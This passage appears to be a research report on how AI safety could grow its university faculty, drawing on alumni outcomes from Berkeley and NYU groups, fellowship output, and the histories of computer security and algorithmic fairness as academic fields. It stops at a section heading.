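A research lead is someone who sets a research direction and supervises others in it. Job titles don't always show who does this, so the table counts professors and anyone who founded or directs an organisation that does research. It does not count a "research scientist" or "member of technical staff", because companies give these titles to people with and without teams.

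| Current role | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernandez Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) |
| Leads research elsewhere | 2 | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
| Researcher at a company or non-profit | 6 | Lawrence Chan (METR), Michael Dennis and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
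| Other work in AI safety | 2 | Daniel Filan (MATS), Vael Gates (FAR.AI) |
| Outside the field, or unclear | 2 | Thanard Kurutach (formerly Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

The Center for AI Safety and METR are both non-profits, and METR tests AI models. Filan is a research manager, a job that does not normally include choosing the research direction. The list still has Kurutach at Cruise, a self-driving car company that General Motors absorbed in 2025, so his present job is unclear. Gilbert runs his own company, but it is unclear from its name and his title whether it does research.

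Five of the 15 are research leads, or one in three. The number may be higher, since Shah finished in 2020 and could well be directing other people's work by now. Counting him and Gilbert would make it seven, or nearly half. The list is somewhat out of date, as it still has Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor, while he now gives his title as associate professor. Chan and Filan may never have finished their doctorates, since their biographies still describe them as students.

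A typical safety group probably does worse than this. Berkeley can choose from some of the best applicants in the world, and a centre has little reason to keep former students who left research on its website. The centre also deserves only part of the credit for its graduates. Sadigh began her doctorate in 2012, four years before the centre opened, and works mainly on robots that interact with people. Shah started out in program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and joined the centre in his fourth year after deciding that safe AI was important.

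All three professors started their doctorates in 2012 or 2013. None of the nine students whose time at the centre ended in 2021 or later is a professor. Some may still become one, but Hadfield-Menell was due to start at MIT only a year after leaving Berkeley, so the wait isn't always long. A more likely explanation is that safety researchers now have far more places to work. In 2018, a graduate who wanted to lead safety research had few employers to choose from outside universities. Gleave and Hendrycks, who finished in 2023 and 2022, run their own organisations, and Toyer joined OpenAI's model safety team.

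### Postdocs are more likely to become professors

The centre's alumni also include two postdocs who became assistant professors, Karthika Mohan at Oregon State and Erdem Biyik at the University of Southern California. Another former research fellow, Alex Turner, went to Google DeepMind.

The same difference is sharper in He He's language-processing group at New York University. In November 2024, the group's alumni list, *PhD students*, included three recent doctoral graduates, who had gone to Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Three recent postdocs had all become assistant professors, at George Washington University, Purdue and NYU Shanghai. One of them, Shi Feng, had also worked with Samuel Bowman, whose alignment group closed that year, so at least one of Bowman's former collaborators now has his own group to build.

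Across Berkeley and New York, five of the six postdocs became professors, compared with three of the 18 doctoral students. The postdoc itself may not account for all of this fivefold difference, because people usually take a badly paid temporary job at a university when they want a permanent one, while those who prefer a company can go there straight after the doctorate.

Still, a funder who wants more professors should take the difference seriously. A two-year postdoc costs roughly $155,000 to $230,000 at engineering postdoc rates, less than half the cost of most doctorates. If a good graduate would otherwise leave the university for lack of money, funding those two years could produce a professor quite cheaply. If the graduate would have found another postdoc anyway, the funder's money mostly replaces money from another grant.

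Two centres are too few to give a reliable rate, and other groups could easily differ. Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT has already produced one professor, Stephen Casper at Harvard, but we can't infer from his case what happened to everyone else who studied there. A fair study would choose the groups before looking at what became of their students. It could use the eight academic groups that Effective Thesis' *Human-aligned artificial intelligence* listed in January 2023, which include those of Russell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Krueger and Hadfield-Menell. It would then follow everyone who entered, including those who dropped out. Some would be hard to trace, because Krueger's group has since moved from Cambridge to Montreal and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also on the list, closed in 2024.

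### How many new leads and professors a year?

The professors who work mainly on safety can produce about 25 doctoral graduates a year. At the Berkeley rate of one in three, about eight of each year's graduates would eventually become research leads.

There is more evidence on professorships, though it comes from neighbouring fields. Siddhartha Roy and colleagues found that US engineering PhD graduates had an average 12.4 per cent chance of getting a tenure-track post between 2006 and 2021, according to *Few tenure-track jobs for engineering Ph.D.s, study finds* (2024).

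In computing, the departments in the Computing Research Association's survey filled 303 assistant professor posts in 2025, about a third of them with people from other universities, which leaves around 200 newcomers. Departments in the same survey awarded 2,198 doctorates, so there was roughly one newcomer hired for every 11 graduates, or 9 per cent. The share of graduates who become professors is probably a little higher, because some take posts abroad or at colleges that award no doctorates.

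| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates who become research leads | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 7 in 15 |
| New leads from 25 graduates | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Share of graduates who become professors | 9% | 12.4% | 20% |
| New professors from 25 graduates | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The high estimate of research leads adds Shah and Gilbert to the Berkeley count, and the low estimate halves the Berkeley rate to allow for less famous universities. Twenty per cent of the Berkeley graduates became professors, a rate the centre's recent students have not matched so far. The new leads include the new professors, and most of the new leads will need several years after the doctorate before they supervise anyone.

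### Does the faculty replace itself?

A professor who leaves takes away all the graduates they would have trained later, so the faculty can grow from its own students only if each professor trains more than one successor on average. The number of successors is:

successors per professor = g × p × L

Here g is the number of doctoral graduates per professor per year, p is the share of those graduates who become safety professors, and L is the average number of years a professor stays in the job. If 50 professors together produce 25 graduates a year, g is 0.5. If p is 12.4 per cent, a professor then needs to stay about 16 years to train one successor.

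How long they stay depends on how many leave for companies. The table assumes that nobody stays longer than 30 years. Its three rows use the 2021 departure rates for US AI researchers aged 40 and over, of all ages, and under 40.

| Professors leaving each year | Average years in post | Successors if p = 9% | If p = 12.4% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 26 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3.4% | 19 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
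| 6.6% | 13 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

In the middle of the table, 50 professors would train about 60 successors over their careers, but this growth would take decades to make much difference. If professors of all ages left at the rate of those under 40, the faculty would shrink unless more than about 15 per cent of graduates became safety professors. Keeping a professor for longer both delays the need for a successor and gives the professor more time to train one.

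Computing as a whole does much better at filling its posts. In 2022 departments in the US and Canada hired 915 faculty members of all kinds, and Stanford HAI reports that 43 per cent came from other academic positions. The other 520 or so were new arrivals. In the same year 405 people left, about 250 of them for reasons other than a job at another university, so computing gained about two people for each one it lost.

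AI safety can recruit from those arrivals as well as from its own students, and so far it has relied mostly on the arrivals. A department that loses its safety professor may hire a machine learning graduate who has become interested in safety. It may equally hire a database expert, which fills the post but leaves the field with one fewer safety professor. Researchers returning from companies are unlikely to fill many gaps, since the share of new faculty who came from industry fell from 13 per cent in 2019 to 7 per cent in 2022.

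Some safety professors have already trained other safety professors. Biyik did his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford, then a postdoc with Russell and Anca Dragan, before becoming a professor. Hadfield-Menell was a student of Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, and Casper was a student of Hadfield-Menell. Each line took more than ten years to go from one professor's doctorate to the next professor's job.

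### Where present leads trained

Gleave, Hendrycks, Dragan and Steinhardt have all led safety research outside universities, and all four were doctoral students. Gleave and Hendrycks trained at Russell's centre, but Dragan did her doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon. Steinhardt did his at Stanford with Percy Liang, then a postdoc at OpenAI, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. He now runs a research group at Berkeley and the non-profit Transluce.

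The fact that all four leads have doctorates is weak evidence that a lead needs one, because university websites and academic biographies are bound to turn up people with academic careers. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has no university degree. A more representative sample would include every team lead at, say, five companies, five non-profits and two government institutes, and record each person's education. The share with doctorates would probably be well above half but clearly below 100 per cent.

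Half of this tiny sample earned their doctorates in groups that did not work mainly on safety, as did some professors. Krueger, for example, did his graduate work in Montreal with the deep learning researchers Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. Bengio did not launch his own safety organisation until 2025.

The estimate of eight leads a year therefore covers only those who train with today's safety professors. Other groups will produce more, as Liang's did with Steinhardt, but nobody knows how many, because that depends on how many able researchers move into safety after the doctorate. Someone who started a doctorate in 2012 could hardly have found a safety group to join, but as more professors specialise in safety, the share of leads who trained with them should rise.

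### Research fellowships produce far more people

Short research fellowships are the field's other main source of new researchers. According to the April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, they are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows this year, which is 80 to 100 times the estimated 25 doctoral graduates.

Much of that difference comes from the length of the training. If the average fellowship lasts three months full-time, this year's fellows will receive 500 to 625 years of training in total. Twenty-five doctoral graduates, at 5.7 years each, have received about 140 years. By that measure, fellowships provide about four times as much training as safety doctorates.

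MATS reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded an organisation in the field. Of the 15 Berkeley students, at least eight (53 per cent) clearly work on AI safety now, and one in three became leads. These figures do not justify favouring either fellowships or doctorates.

If a high share of a fellowship's graduates go on to work in safety, that could mean only that the fellowship is good at finding people who would have done so anyway. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and most applicants have already decided that they want to work on safety. A doctoral student at Berkeley, by contrast, may have come to study robotics.

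Fellows also differ in experience. A 21-year-old student and a software engineer who has worked for ten years can join the same programme, and the engineer might be leading a team within a year. That would be partly because of the fellowship, but the same engineer might also have reached that job through a doctorate, though later.

Founding an organisation is also a different measure of success from leading research, because a founder may run events or place job candidates, and a professor can lead research without founding anything. MATS also reports on its own alumni, and those still in the field are probably the easiest to find and the most willing to answer. Both MATS and university centres have an interest in looking successful.

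Applying the MATS figures to other fellowships is particularly risky. If 10 per cent of this year's fellows founded organisations, they would add 200 to 250 founders to a field that had only about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025. That is hardly believable, even with several founders per organisation. According to the April review, fellowships in general probably did not do much better than 80 per cent at keeping people in AI safety, and short or remote ones might do worse for several reasons.

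Many people do both a doctorate and a fellowship such as MATS, and each programme can count them as its own success. A student can spend a summer at MATS before or during a doctorate. The two kinds of training also share teachers. MATS's *David Krueger* shows that Krueger mentors fellows while also working as a professor in Montreal, so the time he spends with fellows may leave less for doctoral students. Filan, meanwhile, went from Russell's group to managing research at MATS.

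MATS could compare the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers. Fellowships receive so many applications that reviewers have little time for each, so luck probably decides many close cases. Some of the rejected applicants will have started doctorates instead. Comparing them with the fellows who did not start one would show much more about the two routes than the alumni figures do, if MATS could find enough people in each group and waited long enough for them to become leads.

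## How did computer security build its university faculty?

In 2001 the US had only a few dozen professors with a strong background in computer security research, roughly as many as AI safety has worldwide today. By about 2010, seven to ten years after the first sizeable public programmes for security research began, security was a standard area of computer science. Universities in the US and Canada were awarding around 70 doctorates a year in the field, probably enough to replace its professors as they left. Research grants seem to have mattered most, but alarming attacks helped persuade Congress to pay for them. Universities still struggle to hire security professors, partly because companies pay more.

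### Four research centres in 1997

Dorothy Denning finished a doctorate in computer security at Purdue University in 1975 and then joined its faculty. She started a regular course in data security in 1981, and her teaching assistant, Matt Bishop, finished a security doctorate under her in 1984. Few other departments had a professor who specialised in security. According to *Ph.D.s in Cybersecurity* (2026), a history from CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, students at most other universities had to beg a computer science professor to let them study viruses or break-ins.

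*One View of A Critical National Need*, Eugene Spafford's written testimony to Congress in February 1997, lists four university research centres in computer security. The largest was COAST, a laboratory Spafford had started at Purdue in 1992. It had almost a dozen professors, half of them with research funding, and more than 35 students. The University of California, Davis, had seven professors, and George Mason University had "several". The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee had three, and had announced its centre only three months earlier.

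Universities in the US and Canada had awarded about 5,500 computing doctorates over the previous five years. Only 16 were for security research at the four centres, and only three of those 16 graduates went into academic careers. The CERIAS history treats the 16 as the national total, but Spafford wrote that other universities undoubtedly produced some security graduates too. The history itself estimates that there were 5 to 10 a year nationwide in the decade after 1988.

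The military had paid for much of the earlier research, so it concentrated on keeping classified data secret and did little for ordinary computers. Spafford wrote that the military had discouraged some work for fear that researchers would discover ways into government systems. Graduates also believed that it was harder to publish and get tenure with practical security research than with abstract theory. Grants rarely covered support staff, so professors spent a lot of time on clerical work, which made their jobs look less attractive to students.

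Spafford proposed measures that he thought would cost a total of $20 million to $25 million a year. They included scholarships or forgivable loans for graduate students, long-term support for the existing centres, and help for new ones. He also wanted an award for people about to finish a doctorate, which they could use only if they took a tenure-track post and stayed for a minimum number of years. The award would have drawn them into teaching and helped them start their research.

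### The programmes that followed

After the testimony, Spafford discussed his ideas with staff from Congress, the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. He traces three programmes to those discussions in CERIAS's *Centers of Academic .... Adequacy* (2008), though he doesn't claim sole credit and says none was quite what he had proposed.

The earliest program was the NSA's Centers of Academic Excellence. On 11 May 1999 the agency gave this title to seven universities, including Purdue, UC Davis and George Mason. NSA (1999) explained that employers increasingly needed people who could protect information. To qualify, universities had to show that their courses met federal training standards. The agency did not commit any funding with the title, so the program probably had little direct effect on the number of professors.

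The next programme, Scholarship for Service, was for students. The White House announced it in January 2000, and it later became known as CyberCorps. The federal government pays for a student's degree, and the student then works for it for an agreed period. This helps agencies recruit, but it takes graduates away from universities, at least at first. *Academia and Education in Information Security*, a critique from the Davis security laboratory, called the White House plan a good first step but a short-term one, because it focused on training and awareness.

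CyberCorps scholarships committed students to a few years of government work, but they still helped Purdue build a programme where future professors could train. The university started an interdisciplinary security degree in 2000, with master's students on one of the first CyberCorps awards. The programme grew quickly and later won approval to award doctorates, according to CERIAS.

Money for research came more slowly. William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, told a congressional hearing in October 2001 that no funding agency had ever believed it was responsible for basic research on computer and network security (Route Fifty, *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say*, 2001). He thought the government's short-term programmes had failed to attract the best people.

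Spafford testified at the same hearing, with data from colleagues at 23 universities, which averaged three or four computer science professors working on security, or roughly 70 to 90 in total. *Statement of Eugene H. Spafford* reports that, apart from two universities with large project grants, security professors averaged $105,000 a year each in research funding. At that rate, the other 21 universities had less than $8 million a year in total, about a third of what he had asked for in 1997. Some professors kept equipment and students in storage closets, and many spent much of their time teaching basic computing.

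The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, offered $5 million in security research grants that year. It received 133 applications and funded nine. The Senate then proposed no money for the following year, which would leave some of the nine projects unfinished. A doctoral student on one of these grants would have had to find other support within a year or two.

The third programme that Spafford traces to his 1997 proposals changed this. When he testified in 2001, NSF had just announced a research programme called Trusted Computing. In November 2002 Congress passed the Cyber Security Research and Development Act, which authorised research and education programmes (Colwell, 2003). NSF later ran a programme called Cyber Trust, which became Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. Grants from these programmes could pay doctoral students directly, without requiring them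 to work for the government afterwards.

The three programmes didn't include the award for new professors. Congress and the agencies left the hiring to departments. Young security researchers could apply for NSF's general early-career grants, but those grants didn't require a university to create a security post.

### How quickly the field grew

The table shows the number of security doctorates a year. The first two rows come from Spafford's testimony and the others from the Computing Research Association's yearly survey of computing departments.

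| Years | What the count covers | Security doctorates a year |
|---|---|---|
| About 1992–96 | Four US research centres | 3 |
| About 1999–2001 | 23 US universities | 7 |
| 2008–11 | Departments in the US and Canada | 72 |
| 2023 | Departments in the US and Canada | 79 |

The figure for 2008–11 is a yearly average based on the 287 security doctorates in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee In-Depth* (2012). The figure for 2023 comes from a paper by Morris, Hammon and colleagues (2024) on the shortage of security teachers. The early rows leave out many universities, so the table exaggerates the growth. If the CERIAS estimate of 5 to 10 a year is right for the early period, the number grew seven- to fourteenfold.

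Growth in computing as a whole explains only a little of the growth in security doctorates. The number of computing doctorates rose from about 1,100 a year in the mid-1990s to about 1,800 in 2008–11. If security had kept pace, it would have produced 8 to 16 doctorates a year by then. Instead, it produced more doctorates than operating systems or programming languages, two subjects that every computer science department already taught.

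Security's share of computing doctorates then seems to have stopped growing. It was 4.0 per cent of those in the survey in 2008–11 and 4.2 per cent in 2023. Security was the third most common specialty in one later survey, according to Inside Higher Ed, but its share could still have been small, because AI accounted for 28 per cent and the rest was spread across many specialties.

CERIAS instead estimates that the US produced 30 to 50 security doctorates a year after 1999 and at least 100 to 150 a year in the latest period. These estimates are rough, because Rob Morton, a Purdue graduate, compiled them partly with Google's Gemini chatbot. They also include dissertations on privacy and cryptography, which the survey may put under other specialties. Between those periods, while serving on a presidential advisory committee, Spafford estimated that fewer than 100 people a year earned security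 doctorates in the US, about 15 of them at Purdue, according to Government Technology's *Guarding Information*. All these figures show that the number had grown several times over since 1997, but they don't show whether it has grown much since 2011.

Purdue's computer security faculty seems to have kept growing, but the university's own numbers include loosely connected people. CERIAS, which succeeded COAST in 1998, had nearly 80 affiliated professors from 20 departments by 2011, according to Route Fifty's *Purdue forges top cyber research center* (2011). By January 2026 it had more than 150.

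Cybersecurity publications began to rise at about the right time for the grants to have helped. Furstenau and colleagues (2020), cited by Morris and colleagues, found few papers on cybersecurity between 1999 and 2004 and growing numbers from 2005. Some of that rise may reflect the spread of the word "cybersecurity", since the study found no use of it before 1999.

### When could the faculty replace itself?

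In 2001 security professors were training far fewer than the one successor each that a faculty needs to replace itself. The 23 universities had about 80 professors and seven doctorates a year, or 0.08 doctorates per professor. If 19 per cent of graduates became professors, as three of the 16 did in the 1990s, and a professor stayed 19 years, the middle estimate for AI safety, then:

0.08 × 0.19 × 19 ≈ 0.3 successors

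The field therefore had to hire people from other subjects to stay the same size, let alone grow.

There is a count of security doctorates for 2008–11, but not of security professors. Computing departments now produce 0.45 doctorates a year per professor. At that rate, 72 doctorates a year would imply about 160 security professors, twice as many as the 23 universities had in 2001. Each would train about 1.6 future professors if 19 per cent of graduates became professors, or 1.1 if the share were 12.4 per cent, the figure found for engineering.

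By this estimate, computer security was training enough graduates to replace its professors by about 2010. But if the field already had more than about 260 professors, 72 graduates a year would have been too few even at the higher rate. Security professors may also have left for companies sooner than AI safety professors are likely to.

The field took about seven to ten years to reach this point counting from 2001, when the first sizeable public research programmes began, or 16 to 19 years counting from COAST's opening in 1992. Rebecca Bace, a government official, championed the original funding for the Purdue and Davis groups in the early 1990s, according to her comment on Spafford's CERIAS post. The later programmes depended on this smaller, earlier investment because they needed professors who could use the money and supervise students.

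### Grants, employers and attacks

Employers wanted security specialists well before universities produced many. In 1997 companies were offering new security PhDs from Purdue almost $100,000, while assistant professors in computing earned an average of about $67,900 for a full year's work. Some senior security professors had received offers well above $200,000. Demand from employers mostly took people out of universities, which suggests that it was not enough to build a faculty.

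The timing fits research grants better. A student who joined a security group in 2002 and took just under six years would have finished around 2008, the first year of the Computing Research Association's count. But some of the 2008 graduates must have started before the new grants reached their groups, so the grants can't explain all of the growth. Departments were probably already becoming more interested in security as the internet spread.

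Attacks helped by making the problem hard to ignore. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted the early internet. CERIAS dates modern academic security from that attack. Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate responses to attacks, and Purdue and Davis later built their research groups. In 2001 Spafford told Congress that recorded incidents were more than doubling each year and that losses were in the tens of billions of dollars. The hearing came a month after the terrorist attacks of 11 September, when Congress was unusually willing to spend money on security of every kind.

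We therefore can't completely separate the effect of the grants from that of the attacks. Attacks could make students curious and frighten a university's managers, but doctoral students also needed funding for five or six years. But Congress might have continued to treat the subject as it had in 1997 if the attacks hadn't happened.

Student demand seems to have expanded security teaching more than security research. Morris and colleagues report that colleges focused on bachelor's and master's degrees advertise for professors of security more than of any other field, whereas research universities are most interested in AI. In March 2024 they surveyed about 450 institutions with the NSA title. Of the 105 that replied, 74 per cent described student demand for security courses as high or very high. Yet the share of computing doctorates in security had barely changed since 2008–11. Having more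 undergraduates gave colleges a reason to hire security teachers, but it didn't necessarily increase the number of people with the doctorates those jobs required.

NSF continued to fund security after 2011, but the number of doctorates in the survey hardly rose, which is another reason not to give grants too much credit. The number may have stayed nearly flat partly because the boundary between security and AI has moved. CERIAS notes that MIT and Stanford have trained PhDs in attacks on AI systems, and a survey could easily count those graduates under AI.

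### Centres that taught but did no research

The NSA title spread much faster than research groups did. The list of holders grew from seven universities in 1999 to 23 before the 2002 additions and 94 by 2008. More than 400 institutions now hold a title of some kind, according to the CAE Community's *The National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity (NCAE-C) Program's History*.

Spafford thought in 2008 that the country had at most a dozen centres of real excellence. Purdue let its title lapse that year, and he suggested "Centers of Adequacy" as a better name. The standards were designed for training people to run computer systems, and a commercial course lasting a few days could meet some of them. He worried that people outside the field would see the weaker universities on the list and conclude that security wasn't a serious subject.

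The title had also brought Purdue no money in nearly ten years. CERIAS calculated that if the agencies found $5 million and divided it among 100 centres, each would get $50,000, perhaps enough for one student after overhead. With only ten centres, each would get $500,000. A former director of another centre said the title had attracted students, but almost all of them wanted training and certificates and had no interest in joining the centre's research.

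The NSA added a separate research title in 2008 for universities that award doctorates. Purdue took it in 2010, calling this "the least-effort solution to a problem" in CERIAS's *Centers of ... Adequacy, Revisited* (2010). An undated NIST summary, probably from the late 2010s, lists 209 designated institutions, 66 of them with the research title. So about two-thirds had a title only for teaching or specialised operations. Some of these may still have done research, since applying was optional and took a lot of work. Purdue itself had no title between 2008 and 2010.

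The criticism is fair if the purpose was to produce professors, but the NSA mainly wanted more trained professionals. *Building the Cybersecurity Workforce Pipeline*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), leaves out doctorates and describes certificates, two-year degrees and bachelor's degrees as the main sources of security workers. Even in 2008, Spafford considered the title valuable for small universities that were just starting. By 2019 he was more positive, writing that the centres had improved their courses and helped the field agree on what to teach.

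### Why security professors are still scarce

Most people who could become security professors still go to companies. Of the 79 security PhDs in the 2023 survey, 51 (65 per cent) went into industry, compared with 57.5 per cent of computing PhDs in general. Morris and colleagues also found that typical security jobs paid about 11 per cent more than university teaching in computing or engineering, often to people with only a bachelor's degree. The difference is probably much larger for people with doctorates, because they would be overqualified for many of the security jobs in that comparison.

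Morris and colleagues compared 156 advertised security posts with 15 new PhDs whom they expected to teach the subject. This ratio of ten to one overstates the shortage because a department can also hire a postdoc, a professor from another university or someone with a doctorate in networks or cryptography. The survey also misses some graduates. Federal education statistics for 2022 recorded 118 doctorates from programmes labelled as computer security, although only seven universities awarded them. The paper's own estimate is a range of two to ten openings for each PhD.

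Besides a lack of candidates, institutions in the 2024 survey blamed limited budgets, and most were trying to hire only a few people. Because the survey was about the shortage, institutions with unfilled posts may have been more likely to answer. Zwetsloot and Corrigan, whom Morris and colleagues cite, studied AI teaching and concluded that universities' inability to pay for new posts was a bigger problem than PhDs leaving for industry. The same may be true of security at some universities, but a lack of money for new posts can't explain why a department fails to fill an approved post.

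A university willing to spend enough can still build a large group. According to CERIAS, Georgia Tech and Northeastern University hired aggressively and became the leading producers of security doctorates in recent years. The professors they recruited can now train more students there, but any who came from other universities left vacancies behind.

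## How did algorithmic fairness build its university faculty?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether and why automated systems, such as software that screens job applicants or recognises faces, treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to reduce those differences. The field grew from a one-day workshop in 2014 into a major part of machine learning by 2018, and at least six of eight well-known early authors became professors within three years of finishing their doctorates. Computer security grew after public research grants arrived, but most of these fairness researchers were already professors when their field's main public programme made its first awards in 2020. They could manage without those grants because their research was cheap and because business, policy and information schools wanted to hire them too.

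### From a workshop to a conference

In 2011 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil left a job in industry to study the harm that data-driven models can do. She recalled on her blog mathbabe (2014), in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, that as far as she knew, nobody was paying attention to the subject. She wrote the post just after a workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, who had trained in media studies, organised the workshop. Hardt and Barocas (2014), in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, justified it by citing growing anxiety about automated decisions in areas such as employment and policing, and a White House review of "big data" earlier that year.

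The workshop, known as FAT/ML, became a series, and researchers in language processing and recommender systems started similar workshops. In February 2018 the organisers held a separate conference, now called FAccT, at New York University's law school. They expected more than 450 people and scheduled 17 peer-reviewed papers (FAccT, 2018). *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes how the subject grew in about two years from "a niche topic with a trickle of papers" to a major subfield.

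A conference with published proceedings helps young researchers more than a workshop does, because hiring and tenure committees count its papers. It also gives a department a list of people who can review a candidate's work. By 2021 the conference had published 224 papers and abstracts, and 918 people had been authors, reviewers or organisers. Nobody seems to have counted the professors among them. A guess that one in ten was a professor working mainly on fairness gives about 90, compared with about 50 in AI safety today.

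### Public and foundation money

NSF had supported some fairness research for years, but it started its first programme dedicated to the subject in 2019, jointly with Amazon. The first call offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects of up to three years (NSF, 2019). NSF and Amazon each planned to give about $10 million over the programme's life, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021).

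The programme made 21 awards in its first two rounds and 13 in its last, in 2022, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*. The 2022 awards shared up to $9.5 million, or about $730,000 each, enough for about eight student-years on a federal grant. The programme's full $20 million would have paid for about 39 doctorates if all of it had gone to students. NSF planned to spend $20 million on its AI safety programme in 2023.

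Foundations funded a broader subject, public interest technology, which covers the use of technology for the public good. In 2019 the Ford and Hewlett foundations and New America, a think tank, set up the Public Interest Technology University Network with 21 colleges and universities. Ford had earlier funded women's studies when that field was new, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good*.

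The network aimed to support faculty hiring as well as new courses, Inside Higher Ed reported. Its first grants totaled $3.1 million, according to New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology*. Split equally among the 21 members, that would be about $148,000 each, enough to develop a course but not to pay a professor for long. The network later grew to 48 members, but its grants probably did more to expand teaching than to add research groups.

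### Where eight early authors found posts

The table gives the first professorships of eight researchers who published early work on fairness or helped run the field's conference. The gaps are in calendar years, so some could be off by a year.

| Researcher | Doctorate | First professorship | Gap in years | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Chouldechova | Statistics, Stanford, 2014 | Public policy, Carnegie Mellon, 2014 | 0 | Microsoft Research |
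| Manish Raghavan | Computer science, Cornell, 2021 | Business and computer science, MIT, 2022 | 1 | – |
| Emma Pierson | Computer science, Stanford, 2020 | Computer science, Cornell Tech, 2021 | 1 | Berkeley |
| Hima Lakkaraju | Computer science, Stanford, 2018 | Business, Harvard, 2020 | 2 | – |
| Solon Barocas | Media studies, New York University, 2014 | Information science, Cornell, 2017 | 3 | Microsoft Research |
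| Jamie Morgenstern | Computer science, Carnegie Mellon, 2015 | Computer science, Georgia Tech, 2018 | 3 | University of Washington |
| Moritz Hardt | Computer science, Princeton, 2011 | Computer science, Berkeley, 2017 or 2018 | 6–7 | Max Planck Institute, Germany |
| Sorelle Friedler | Computer science, Maryland, 2010 | Computer science, Haverford, by 2018 | 8 at most | White House science office, then Haverford |

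Five of the eight were professors before 2020, so universities can't have hired them because of the NSF–Amazon awards. Four of the eight got their first post wholly or partly outside computer science, in business, public policy or information science. Two have since moved to Microsoft Research, where they can publish but, unlike professors, don't have their own doctoral students.

A list like this makes the path look easier than it was, because people become well known partly through having a professorship. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wrote what may be the field's most famous paper, and neither went on to a conventional professorship. Buolamwini runs a non-profit, the Algorithmic Justice League. Gebru went to Google and later founded an independent research institute.

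Most of the younger professors in the table didn't train with fairness specialists, because there were hardly any. Jon Kleinberg advised Raghavan at Cornell, and Pierson and Lakkaraju worked with Jure Leskovec at Stanford. Kleinberg and Leskovec were already well known for research on networks. They had funding, places for students and a reputation that search committees trusted, so their students could work on a new subject with little risk to their careers.

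### Why did the field grow so quickly?

Low computing costs made it easy to start research on algorithmic fairness. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the conference's first 224 papers and found 75 that used ready-made datasets. The most common were Adult Income (19 per cent of the 75), COMPAS (17 per cent), which contains risk scores from US courts, and German Credit (11 per cent). All three are public and small. German Credit has only 1,000 records, so a student can run an experiment on an old laptop in seconds. Low costs can only be part of the explanation, though, because departments don't hire in every subject that is cheap to study.

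The subject also gave theorists clearly defined problems. A paper by Chouldechova and colleagues at the 2018 conference was about software that helps a child protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. Suppose such a tool covers two groups of 100 families. In the first group 50 families need help, and in the second 20 do. In both groups the tool flags 70 per cent of the families in need, and 70 per cent of the families it flags need help.

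The tool flags 50 families in the first group, 15 of them wrongly. Those 15 are 30 per cent of the 50 families in the group who didn't need a visit. In the second group, it flags 20 families, six of them wrongly, or 7.5 per cent of the 80 who didn't need a visit. So the tool is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable measures, but a family that doesn't need a visit is four times as likely to get one if it belongs to the first group.

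Better programming can't remove this conflict. Let p be the share of families who need help, PPV the share of flagged families who need it, and FNR the share of families in need that the tool misses. Then:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than in another, a tool that makes mistakes can't have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate for both. Chouldechova published this result in 2017, a year after Raghavan proved a related one with Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. A search committee of theorists could check such a proof without knowing anything about social work, which made its author much easier to hire than someone with an important but vague worry.

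Scandals helped bring in a wider group of researchers. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was more likely to give Black defendants who did not reoffend a high risk score than white ones. The boom in papers started at about that time. Researchers uncovered some of the scandals themselves. Buolamwini and Gebru's paper, in the *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*, found that commercial software misjudged the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, a result that non-specialists could easily understand. The scandals sped up the field's growth but did not start it, since the first workshop came two years before the COMPAS story.

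The evidence that departments hired people to meet a demand for teaching is weaker. The university network paid for courses, and Craig Wills's count of posts shows that by 2023 computer science departments were naming fairness and AI ethics in job advertisements. But most of the people in the table had been hired several years earlier, though some departments may already have wanted someone to teach ethics without saying so.

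The variety of possible employers seems to have mattered more. Laufer and colleagues classed 61 per cent of the conference's papers as science or engineering, 30 per cent as humanities, social sciences or arts, and about 10 per cent as law. A candidate whom computer scientists considered too political could therefore apply to an information school, and one with a strong mathematical result could apply to a business school, which may well pay better.

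### The dispute over company money

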